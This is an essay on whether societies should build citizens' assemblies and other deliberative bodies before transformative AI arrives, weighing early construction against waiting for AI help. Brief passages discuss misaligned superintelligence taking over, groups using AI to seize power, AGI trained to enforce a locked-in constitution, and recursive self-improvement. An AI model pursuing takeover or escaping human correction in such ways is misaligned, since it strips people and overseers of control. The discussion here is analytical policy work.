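# Building institutions for public deliberation before transformative AI

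## What deliberative bodies are, and why AI raises a question of timing

Deliberative bodies are groups of ordinary people who study and discuss a public question, then give their conclusions to whoever has the power to act. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, in which roughly 50 to 200 people, chosen by lottery, spend several days or weekends on an issue before making recommendations. Governments have consulted such groups on subjects ranging from hospital services to climate policy. Some writers on the long-term future now want to use them for decisions about artificial intelligence, but they disagree about when to start building them.

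Political theorists use *sortition* to mean choosing people for a public role by lottery, and *mini-public* to mean a small body that resembles the population. Citizens' juries are mini-publics of a few dozen people. The deliberative poll, a mini-public devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, works differently from an assembly. Organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing material, bring them together (typically for a weekend) for moderated discussion and questions to experts, and then repeat the survey. Participants write no recommendations and need not agree. The before-and-after figures give an estimate of what the public might think if it could look into the matter.

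In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside part of its budget, residents propose projects, officials check that they are feasible, and residents vote on which to fund. There is usually no lottery, so anyone who lives there can take part. The vote normally decides how the city spends the money, while an assembly normally only advises.

All three differ from the familiar ways of consulting the public. In an election, nearly every adult may vote and the result is binding, but voters choose between candidates or parties, and nobody asks them to study a single issue first. Pollsters draw a sample, as assembly organisers do, but they don't give people a chance to prepare before answering. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, adds that polls typically cover only a few judgements and that the wording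 of a question can shift the answers. In an open consultation, a ministry publishes a proposal and anyone may comment. Respondents select themselves, which favours companies and campaign groups with staff to write submissions.

### One assembly, from mandate to reply

Suppose a government wants advice on how drivers should pay for roads. It starts with a mandate that sets out a question, a budget, a deadline and an outside team to run the event. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a study of close to 300 cases by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, includes two good-practice principles for this stage. The question should be clear and linked to a public problem, and the authority should commit in public to respond to the recommendations or act on them. The wording of the question also matters, because members have more room to develop their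 own recommendations if they are asked "How should drivers pay for roads?" than if they are asked "Should the government adopt its road-charging plan?"

A two-stage lottery then fills the seats. The members spend the first sessions learning from officials, academics, campaigners on both sides and people whom the policy would affect. Under the OECD's principles, they can also ask for further information. Whoever picks the speakers has real influence over the outcome, which is one reason the OECD wants an arm's-length team in charge.

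Members spend most of the remaining time in discussion at small tables, each with a facilitator who keeps the talk on the question and draws out those who have said little. Each group reports to the full room, and organisers reshuffle the groups so that members hear from different people. The OECD recommends at least four full days in person, because people need time to learn, weigh the evidence and write.

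Small groups of members then draft proposals, others criticise them, and the wording goes through several rounds before the whole assembly votes, usually item by item. Some assemblies adopt any proposal that wins a simple majority, while others require more. The final document often gives the level of support for each recommendation, so readers can tell near-unanimity from a narrow majority.

Finally, the government officially accepts, amends or rejects each recommendation and gives its reasons. The OECD asks it to keep reporting on its progress in carrying out those it accepted. In most cases no law requires any of this. Even a well-run assembly can have no *uptake*, the usual word for what those in power do with the results.

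### What the lottery can and cannot do

In an illustrative draw, organisers post 20,000 invitations to people chosen at random, and 4 per cent accept, which gives 800 volunteers. Each volunteer fills in a form with their age, sex, region and education. A computer then draws 100 of the 800 under quotas, so that the group matches the census on those four characteristics. An invited person has a 1 in 200 chance of getting a seat, and a volunteer has a 1 in 8 chance on average.

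The quotas correct for differences in who volunteers. Suppose graduates make up 30% of the population but accept more readily than others, so that 360 of the 800 volunteers have degrees. A plain draw would seat about 45 graduates. The quota seats 30, which gives each graduate volunteer a 1 in 12 chance of selection and every other volunteer roughly a 1 in 6 chance.

The selection can still be skewed on traits the form does not cover. Suppose one person in five follows politics closely, in every age group, region and level of education, and these people are six times as likely as everyone else to accept. Their acceptance rate is then 12%, against 2% for the rest. The 4,000 people on the mailing list who follow politics closely yield 480 volunteers and the other 16,000 yield 320, so the first group makes up 60% of the pool. Because that group is spread evenly across the quota groups, quotas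 on age, sex, region or education do not change its share, and about 60 of the 100 seats go to a fifth of the population.

More generally, if a share *p* of the public has some trait and accepts *k* times as often as the rest, its share of the volunteers is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). If *k* were 2 instead of 6, the keen fifth would take a third of the seats, still well above its share of the public. Sending more invitations does not help, because it changes neither *p* nor *k*. With 200,000 invitations and *k* at 6, the pool would grow to 8,000 volunteers, but 60% of them would still be keen.

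Organisers have partial remedies. They can ask about political interest or attitudes on the form and set a quota on the answers, but this corrects only the traits they ask about. They can also pay members, cover their expenses and arrange childcare, as the OECD recommends, to win over people who would otherwise refuse. Spare time, confidence in speaking before strangers and trust in government are plausible sources of bias, and a census records none of them. Tessler and colleagues similarly complain that groups with more time, better coordination or greater knowledge of the process can be over-represented in assemblies and deliberative polls.

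Chance also affects the makeup of an assembly. If the public is evenly split on a question, a perfectly random draw of 100 people would include between 40 and 60 supporters about 19 times out of 20. A narrow vote in an assembly is therefore weak evidence of what a majority of the country would conclude. The lottery's firmer advantage is that no lobby can decide who is invited, and the members do not face re-election.

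### How common these bodies are

Between 1979 and 2023 the OECD tracked 716 deliberative processes in 28 of its member countries, in which public authorities involved more than 80,000 randomly selected people, an average of a little over 110 per process. It recorded 148 new processes from 2021 to 2023. The yearly number peaked at 62 in 2021 and then seems to have dropped, with 86 over the next two years combined. Of those 148 processes, 103 were local or regional and 45 were national. Sixty dealt with the environment.

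Citizens' assemblies in the full sense make up only a small part of this total. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Česnulaitytė broke down an earlier set of 282 cases in OECD countries up to October 2019. Of these, 115 were citizens' juries or panels, which averaged 34 members and four days of meetings, and only six were citizens' assemblies. Cost probably explains some of the gap, since an assembly cost about €1.8 million on average and a jury or panel about €67,000. Organisers often used these processes to assess new technologies between 1995 and 2005, but the practice then declined.

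Nearly all of these were one-off events. A *standing body* is a deliberative institution with a lasting legal or budgetary basis, so it outlives the government that set it up. The OECD collected 19 permanent cases, 13 of them local. The distinction matters for a fast-moving technology because a country that has held a dozen one-off assemblies has facilitators and some experience, but still needs a new mandate, a new budget and a politician willing to ask for an assembly each time a new question comes up.

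Mini-publics have also had only 80,000 participants in more than four decades, while the OECD countries have well over a billion inhabitants. As a result, almost nobody who lives under a decision informed by a mini-public has taken part in one.

### Three goals that pull apart

Fishkin's *trilemma* is the standard statement of this difficulty. People want three things from democracy: inclusion (as many people as possible take part), political equality (everyone's voice or vote counts the same) and deliberation (people think the issue through). A process can achieve any two, but it tends to fall short on the third. In the examples Tessler and colleagues give, a mass vote has inclusion and equality, but most voters have not deliberated. Online forums can combine inclusion with deliberation, but they lack equality because access is uneven and organised interests can take over. Structured exercises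 such as the deliberative poll aim for equality and deliberation, but they involve few people.

Part of the reason is speaking time. If each of 100 members speaks for five minutes, the meeting takes a little over eight hours. With a million members, it would take nine and a half years without a break. Splitting the million into 100,000 groups of ten would give everyone time to speak, but no group would hear the others, and somebody would have to merge 100,000 sets of conclusions. Whoever did the merging would hold power that the participants did not share.

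The trilemma's three goals are in tension, but nobody has proved them incompatible. Assemblies ease the tension by replacing participation with an equal chance of participation, though the worked example shows that the chance is equal only among people equally disposed to say yes. People outside the assembly have to accept the result of a discussion they did not attend, so assemblies depend heavily on *legitimacy*. In surveys, this means how far people accept a decision process as fair and binding, while in theory it means whether they have good reason to. AI mediation is the use of a language model to summarise views, draft common statements or moderate discussion among people who take part themselves. Interest in it comes largely from the hope that software could merge people's views quickly and fairly.

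### How much time there may be

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, possibly within a few years. Industrialisation took generations, and parliaments, trade unions and factory inspectorates developed alongside it, often late and after much avoidable harm. A change of similar size within a few years would leave public institutions little time to adapt, and the important choices, such as who controls the most capable systems and who shares in the gains, might be hard to reverse.

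The question of timing therefore depends on an institution's *lead time*, the time from the first proposal until the institution works and people accept its decisions. An assembly system with a lead time of five years would arrive too late if the main decisions about AI fall in year three, but there would be no hurry if they fall in year twenty. Public deliberation can be slow. Tessler and colleagues recall that the United States took 20 years to revise its rules for allocating donor kidneys through rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and advocates. The result, an algorithm that weighs ten variables, won wide praise.

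Nobody can directly measure the time left before transformative AI, so the best available evidence concerns how fast AI is improving, and in particular whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this from inside the AI company Anthropic for about 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, making roughly two years' worth of benchmark progress at the earlier pace in the past twelve months. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

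The doubling is a central estimate, and the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Progress may also be slower on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Outsiders cannot settle these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

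A capability that would have been six years away at the old rate of progress is about five and a half years away at 1.1 times that rate, a little over four at 1.4 times, three at double and about two at 2.9 times. An assembly programme that needs four years would finish with more than a year to spare at 1.1 times the old rate, but about two years late at 2.9 times. These figures assume that the rate stays constant. Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the speed-up could compound, because METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training on its own.

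Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. This doesn't contradict METR, which studied a different company, but it is evidence against treating Anthropic's pace as the pace of the whole field. On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. The safety report is more careful, but the interview is more recent. An executive has reasons to talk up progress, and a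 company has reasons to tell regulators that things are under control.

At a summit in Berkeley in August 2026, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both said they expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028, according to 鲍's *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. They meant a stronger form of self-improvement than today's, in which AI redesigns itself without human help. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said at the summit that current technology was far from this. He also called recursive self-improvement the core rationale for the industry's enormous capital spending, so the industry has a financial interest in these predictions. Even if they prove right, how soon AI transforms society would also depend on how quickly firms and governments put such systems to use.

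The time available also depends partly on choice. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety measures could catch up. If governments or companies slowed AI development, slower institutions would have a better chance of being ready. Otherwise, the evidence favours planning for years rather than decades, with a real possibility of only a few years.

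People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Some would build assemblies now, some would wait until AI can help, some would begin with a fast AI-run consultation, and some would not rely on such bodies at all. Should societies start building institutions for public deliberation before transformative AI arrives, given that these institutions take time to build and nobody knows how much time remains?

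## The case for building the institutions now

The fullest case for an early start comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who write for Forethought, a research group that studies how to navigate very fast AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which problems people can leave to future AI and which they have to work on beforehand. Their list of problems goes well beyond public deliberation and includes new weapons, claims on resources in space and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill makes the link to deliberative democracy and sortition in other work. Put together, the argument has seven premises:

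1. AI that can do the work of human researchers will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.
2. This will force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.
3. Human thought and institutional timetables will not speed up to match.
4. These decisions will go better under procedures that inform people and draw out their considered views, such as deliberative democracy and sortition.
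5. New institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) would not necessarily shorten that by much.
6. Some chances to create them will close before superintelligence can help.
7. Much of the preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary.

The conclusion is that societies should start now.

The forecast of a compressed century rests on growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to run an AI system at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available grows about 2.5-fold. The effective number of "AI researchers" therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times larger at the end of it. Progress does not grow in proportion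 to effort, and they expect slower gains in fields that depend on long or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how faster technological progress would affect decisions by describing the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In another version, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This second version fits citizens' assemblies well, because the OECD's recommended minimum of four full days in person would stay the same even if laboratories became ten times faster.

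### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting is often right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in paying more people to look for drug candidates by hand, since their finds will soon be a tiny part of the total. The *deferral argument* is that nearly every problem should likewise wait until advanced, aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend) can help solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this argument fails under certain conditions, several of which apply to institutions.

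Some problems arise before AI is advanced enough to solve them. A group that used moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company would also control the more advanced AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Citizens would need a working way to influence decisions while power was still spread out. An advisory assembly of a hundred people cannot stop a coup. At most, it could help settle, well in advance, who may control the most capable systems and under what checks.

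Early decisions can also set precedents. Countries are writing norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, though one example doesn't show how often precedents last. Similarly, if the first public body with authority over advanced AI has seats for ministries and companies but none for citizens, later reformers will have to change an arrangement that already has defenders.

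The main reason to start building deliberative bodies now is the time they take to set up. New institutions or treaties can take years to negotiate, MacAskill and Moorhouse write, "in ways that wouldn't necessarily be dramatically sped up by superintelligence". They make a similar case for preparing decision-makers early, because politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, and whoever is in office during the decisive period will rely partly on what they learned before it. The claim about negotiation is plausible, because even if AI drafted a treaty overnight, the parties would still have to persuade their own supporters to accept it. But the claim is worded cautiously ("can", "necessarily"), and the paper has no data on how long institutions take to set up or which steps cause the delay.

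The history of Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, suggests that an institution can start work years before its permanent terms are settled. According to MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), its members began under interim agreements, opened talks on definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later, nine years after the project began. A country could likewise run an assembly under a temporary mandate while it debated a permanent one.

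Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to share the benefits if they win the race to superintelligence. A side has reason to sign beforehand if it values a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources more than a 20% chance of getting all of them. This requires each additional share to be worth less than the one before. If value rises with the square root of the share, for example, the guaranteed 20% is worth about 45% as much as the whole, while the 20% chance is worth only 20% as much. Once one side has won, sharing would only leave it with less, so it has no selfish reason to agree.

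The same logic could apply to companies or parties that agree to give citizens a say over the gains from AI before they know who will control those gains. The agreement weakens as the leaders pull ahead, and some developers may already think they know who will win. The agreement also needs enforcement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible promises to share power are very hard to make, and an advisory assembly cannot make a winner keep its promise.

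By these conditions, work on an assembly's handbooks, briefing materials and selection software can wait, as with the drug candidates, because later AI will probably produce better ones. A settled relationship with parliament, a public that has seen a few assemblies at work, and a law that gives the assembly a role are more like the treaty, so work on them perhaps cannot wait.

### Why better procedures go unused

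Waiting for a superintelligent adviser to recommend better decision procedures may not lead governments to adopt them, MacAskill argues, because good advice has been available for decades and institutions have made little use of it. Researchers have developed voting methods that he considers far superior to plurality rule, in which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. These include approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the Schulze method, in which they rank the candidates and the count compares them in pairs. Researchers have also studied sortition and deliberation as ways to improve voters' understanding. As far as he knows, no major institution has put these lessons to significant use, with the partial exception of instant-runoff voting, a ranked method that he says experts do not regard highly either.

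He attributes this to power. Suppose a party wins most seats with 40% of the vote because two similar rivals split the other 60%. Under approval voting, many supporters of each rival would approve both, and the party would lose. Its legislators would have to pass the reform, and they can see that it would hurt them. Assemblies pose a milder form of the same threat, since they compete with elected politicians for the right to speak for the public. If resistance from incumbents is the obstacle, better knowledge will not remove it, and the procedures chosen for a new institution may last a long time.

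MacAskill's description of current practice is too sweeping. Many democracies elect their parliaments by proportional representation, and incumbents sometimes fail to block reform, as when New Zealand gave up plurality voting after a 1993 referendum. His explanation also weakens the case for starting early, because politicians who would block a powerful assembly in 2035 have the same motive to block one today. The argument is strongest for institutions that do not yet exist, such as a regulator for advanced AI or an international AI project, because nobody yet owes a seat to the old rules. It gives less reason to expect that reformers can change how an established parliament works.

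AI might also make early choices last much longer than they do now. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could write a constitution, train artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have the goal of enforcing it, and give the AGI the power to do so. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who entrench themselves briefly can use that time to entrench themselves for longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between good and bad outcomes that are still possible, will fall by about a third this century. He is not confident that the events behind this estimate will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to justify trying to steer them.

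He gave a historical version in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares society to molten glass that is easy to shape until it cools. Drafters wrote the United States Constitution in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in its early years but only once in the past half-century. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious, along with the book's claims that society is plastic now and that people can shape future values. The Constitution is also an unusual case, because an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, a protection that an ordinary law creating an assembly does not have.

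### Assemblies that speak for future people

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, written before the recent surge in AI, MacAskill and the philosopher Tyler John proposed a permanent deliberative body to correct political short-termism. Elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead. The paper attributes this to ignorance about the future, people's greater concern for themselves and their contemporaries, and pressure from elections, donors and a 24-hour news cycle. Future people, who may greatly outnumber the living, cannot vote.

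John and MacAskill's remedy is a *futures assembly*, a permanent citizens' assembly with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. It would have 50 to 250 members, drawn by lottery, who would serve full time for about two years on a salary comparable to a legislator's. Members would choose their own agenda, call expert witnesses and give the national government non-binding advice. John and MacAskill chose the two-year term to let members build expertise while giving interest groups little time to capture them. When they wrote, no government had created such a body.

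Members would be people alive today, whose interests can conflict with those of people born in 2150. John and MacAskill expect the mandate to lead members to favour the long term, and they cite some research on "Demeny voting", in which parents cast extra votes for their children. That evidence is indirect because parents, unlike members, know the people they are voting for. John returned to the problem in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, which proposes assemblies of young citizens who would be retrospectively accountable to later generations.

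John and MacAskill also claim that a futures assembly's advice would have nearly the authority of a consensus statement from the whole population, and that governments couldn't ignore it without damaging their reputations. The first claim is too strong, because a lottery among volunteers can over-represent people who follow politics closely, and a randomly chosen group that has worked full time for two years no longer thinks like the public it came from. That change may improve the group's advice, but the public has to accept the advice from people who have become unlike them.

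In the longer run they suggest a more powerful upper house devoted to future generations. Its members would again come mostly from a lottery, perhaps with some experts, and every bill would have to pass both houses to become law. Decades later, officials would set members' pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues against radical new institutions of this sort and for adapting existing liberal ones, such as markets and elected government, to future challenges. An advisory assembly attached to a parliament could count as such an adaptation, but a house with a veto on all legislation is much harder to describe that way.

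The paper proposes starting with the modest version because stronger bodies have not survived. It cites the commissioners for future generations in Israel (2001–2006) and Hungary (2008–2012) as evidence that offices with a veto or similar powers are too partisan to outlast a change of government. Advisory bodies can also be abolished. Congress abolished the United States Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies from 1972 to 1995, even though a 1990 survey found that 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful.

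These cases complicate the claim that early choices persist. Procedures that give somebody power tend to last because the people who gain it defend them, but few people defend bodies that restrain the powerful on behalf of those who cannot vote. An early assembly may therefore disappear before the main decisions about AI are made. The gradual strategy also needs time. John and MacAskill wrote of stronger reforms "over the coming decades and centuries". If the main decisions come within a few years, only the weak, advisory version could be in place.

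### A rule for deciding when to build

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the kitchen is on fire. A simple rule makes the comparison more exact. Build early if

*p* · *G* > *C* + *q* · *L*

where *p* is the chance that the decisive period comes before a body built later would be ready, *G* is the gain from having one in time, *C* is the cost of building early, *q* is the chance that the early design is bad and sticks, and *L* is the loss if it does.

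As an illustration, if *G* = 100, *C* = 5, *q* = 0.05 and *L* = 40, the right-hand side is 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 7. With *p* = 0.3, the left-hand side is 30, so building early is clearly better. With *p* = 0.05, it is 5, so waiting is better. The two sides are equal at *p* = 0.07, and building early is better above that value.

The chance *p* should count only the cases in which transformative AI comes after the early body is ready but before the late one is. If it comes before the early body is ready, starting early gains nothing, so *p* is not the same as the chance that transformative AI comes soon. Suppose a body takes four years to build, and the decisive period, if it has not already begun, has the same chance of beginning in any given year. A body started now is ready in year four, and one started three years from now is ready in year seven. The table gives *p* for several combinations,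 with the other values as before.

| Chance per year that the decisive period begins | Years of waiting | *p* | *p* · *G* | Build early (threshold 7)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.33 | 33 | Yes |
| 5% | 3 | 0.12 | 12 | Yes |
| 2% | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | No |
| 50% | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | No |

In the last row, there is a 94% chance that the decisive period begins within four years, before either body is ready. Very short timelines therefore weaken the case for a slow institution almost as much as long ones do. The case is strongest for people who expect the decisive period in the medium term and would otherwise wait many years.

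Informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for AGI, according to *Monday AI Radar 18* (2026). In July 2026 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that transformative AI was likely a decade away. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that evidence for shorter timelines is also evidence that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is more likely. If he is right, the main decisions could come soon after AI becomes useful for building institutions, which leaves less time for anyone who planned to build with its help.

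The gain *G* also depends on whether those in power would act on the assembly's conclusions. If there is only a one in five chance that they would, *G* falls from 100 to 20, and even with a forecast of rapid AI progress (*p* = 0.3) the expected gain is 6, just below the threshold.

Steps with a lower *C* pass the test more easily. At *p* = 0.05, cutting *C* from 5 to 2.5 lowers the threshold to 4.5, which makes building early the better choice again. Draft legislation, a small permanent secretariat or a few pilot assemblies might qualify if they shorten the later work. The average assembly costs €1.8 million, which is trivial for a national government, so most of *C* is probably political effort and whatever else reformers could have done with that effort.

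MacAskill suggests making commitments explicitly temporary to guard against locking in a bad design. A law could lapse after a fixed period unless legislators renewed it, much as Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. This lowers *q*, but at *p* = 0.05 even *q* = 0 would only make the two sides equal. An expiry date also gives opponents an easy way to end a good assembly, and MacAskill notes that interested parties might spend heavily to influence each renewal.

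### The premises that need evidence

The case for building these institutions now holds only if they take a long time to build, mostly because of steps that AI cannot shorten. Convening an assembly, giving it a legal role and getting the losing side to accept its conclusions are separate tasks. If past assemblies went from proposal to recommendations in months, the case would have to rest on the time needed to secure the legal role and the losing side's acceptance.

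The case for building early also depends on trust growing with experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar claim about AI advisers, which officials may be slow to trust, but that is weak evidence of how voters come to accept a body chosen by lottery. Experience could equally make voters cynical if governments kept commissioning assemblies and ignoring them. If trust does not grow over time, an assembly founded just before the decisive period would be as legitimate as one founded ten years earlier, and there would be much less reason to hurry.

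The third requirement is that AI's help stays limited. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) gives a reason to expect this for questions of value. He distinguishes learning, which AI can speed up by finding and explaining facts, from "becoming", in which people change what they care about through their own experience. He argues that an AI's prediction of what someone would choose after years of reflection cannot replace the reflection. The prediction either describes what the person would have chosen anyway or causes the choice it predicts. People could finish reflecting in months only by handing almost all of the reflection to machines.

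Torges's argument, though, applies only to the part of deliberation in which members decide what matters most to them, and that part does not obviously take years to organise. Much of an assembly's work is learning, which includes hearing evidence, comparing options and finding out what others think. AI could plausibly speed up much of this.

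## The case for waiting until AI can help

If AI can soon do most of the work of designing and running an assembly, effort spent on one today may matter little. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the general worry as a dilemma. Superintelligence may be badly misaligned and take over, in which case no assembly built earlier will matter. Or it may be aligned, and people can then ask it for better institutions than they could have designed themselves. In either case, alignment is the only problem that needs work beforehand.

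MacAskill and Moorhouse state this argument in order to answer it, and others also mention it mainly to rebut it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, for example, calls the "punt till later" argument "generally overstated". Milder versions have defenders, at least in online discussion. Commenting on the essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, one reader argues that an AI aligned with a person's considered values would handle unemployment, coups and even moral error as that person would wish. Another commenter would slow or pause AI development, ideally at a point when AI can greatly speed up work on such problems. Neither discusses citizens' assemblies.

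The case for waiting to build institutions is stronger than its lack of advocates suggests. If twenty people spent three years comparing ways to run an assembly, an AI system able to do the work of 10,000 such people would match their 60 person-years in about two days. Their work would then matter only for the period before the system arrived, as would drug candidates that chemists find by hand.

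AI might also remove the limits that keep assemblies small. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that widely trusted AI conversation partners could talk through a complex issue with someone for as long as that person wanted. They cite an experiment in which brief dialogues with GPT-4 cut people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. If every voter had such a partner at almost no cost, and software could merge their conclusions fairly, a country might combine mass participation, equality and careful thought, making an assembly of a hundred people look like a poor substitute. The experiment only modestly supports this, because a conspiracy theory can be checked against facts, while who should control advanced AI is largely a question of values.

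### Testing institutions on simulated citizens

Nobody knows which assembly design works best, partly because assemblies are too rare and expensive to compare. The OECD had counted only six by October 2019. Testing three sizes, two lengths and two ways of picking the experts would mean comparing 12 designs. Running each design five times, to reduce the effect of chance, would take 60 assemblies and cost €108 million at the average of €1.8 million each.

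In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that realistic simulations could test decision-making procedures against one another before anyone founds a new institution. This is a good reason to wait, although he favours an early start. *Artificial Institutions* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, gives the idea some support. In its experiment, the rules of interaction could change what a group of agents did even when the agents' identities, preferences and payoff instructions stayed fixed. A researcher can therefore change one rule, rerun the simulation and see what happens, at very little cost. The results apply to a real assembly only if people would respond to the rules as the agents do.

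So far, simulated citizens do not seem to answer policy questions as real people do. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave a language model 640 Korean profiles, balanced by age, sex, education and region, and had it answer eight policy questions as each person would. The share choosing a given option differed from the share in national surveys by an average of 31 percentage points. The simulated citizens were also much more alike than real people. Two of them with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people.

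The researchers then put agents into groups of six for three rounds of discussion, and between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides. Much of this apparent persuasion did not depend on what the other agents said. When the researchers reran the exercise so that each agent saw only its own earlier statements, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as before in five of the six models tested.

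For a tougher test, Jang and colleagues used a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents and took them through similar stages. The table gives the share in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
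| Before information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

The real panel consistently favoured resuming construction, while all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. All six models could name the real outcome when the researchers asked directly, so they did not fail because they lacked that information.

A defender of waiting can reply that these were early attempts. The models ran with their reasoning turned off, and the simulated discussion lacked the experts, moderators and three days of the real session. The attempts also covered only one poll, in which the panel's overall split hardly moved during the discussion. Other researchers are more hopeful about simulation in general. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a paper on urban planning, cites a *Nature* article by Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large language models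 can predict the results of social science experiments*. Predicting the average response to an experiment is probably easier than predicting how a conversation will change minds, but better models may well manage both.

But testing whether they can will require records of real deliberation. Jang and colleagues could run their test only because South Korea had held a deliberative poll and its organisers had released data from the first survey. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could not check whether particular people changed their minds as the agents did. A country that put off all its assemblies until simulations were good enough would have little evidence of its own for judging when they were. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that gathering good data now can make AI useful sooner.

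Simulations may already help with smaller tasks. Over a debate, Jang and colleagues' agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) proposes simulated debates as a cheap pilot before researchers bring in real participants. An assembly's organisers could use a simulated debate to look for arguments missing from their briefing material, although Jang and colleagues could not test whether the agents' arguments match those real citizens would raise.

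### Who authorises the AI's proposal

Even if simulations could predict real assemblies perfectly, simulated citizens could not consent on behalf of real ones. A forecast that 70% of citizens would accept a rule after discussion does not mean they have accepted it, just as a perfect election forecast does not put anyone in office. People who lost out under the rule could fairly complain that nobody had asked them. Jang and colleagues argue against using simulated citizens to stand in for the public in policy decisions.

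Someone would also have to tell the AI what to aim for. The procedure that best protects minorities may be slower, or may follow the majority less closely, and choosing between these aims is political. The chosen design would then need legal force. A parliament could provide it, but its members would have the same motive to block a rival body as they have today. Reformers who start early would at least face that resistance while many people still share power.

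The commenter who thinks aligned AI would handle nearly everything reaches a similar conclusion. On that view, the remaining task is to make sure the right people are present when the first superintelligence starts up, which the commenter calls a normal problem of politics and bargaining. The essay's author replied that power-hungry people would win such a contest. If either of them is right, the rules for choosing who is present have to exist before the superintelligence does.

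"Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems" also argues against deferral more generally. An aligned superintelligence would either have fixed values or be *corrigible*, meaning it obeys its masters and lets them change its goals. If its values are fixed, people must settle the moral questions before they build it. If it is corrigible, they can take their time over those questions with its help. But whoever gets access first could use it to seize power, and wide access would let bad actors do enormous harm. The essay concludes that deferral fails in both cases and recommends a global pause to give people more time.

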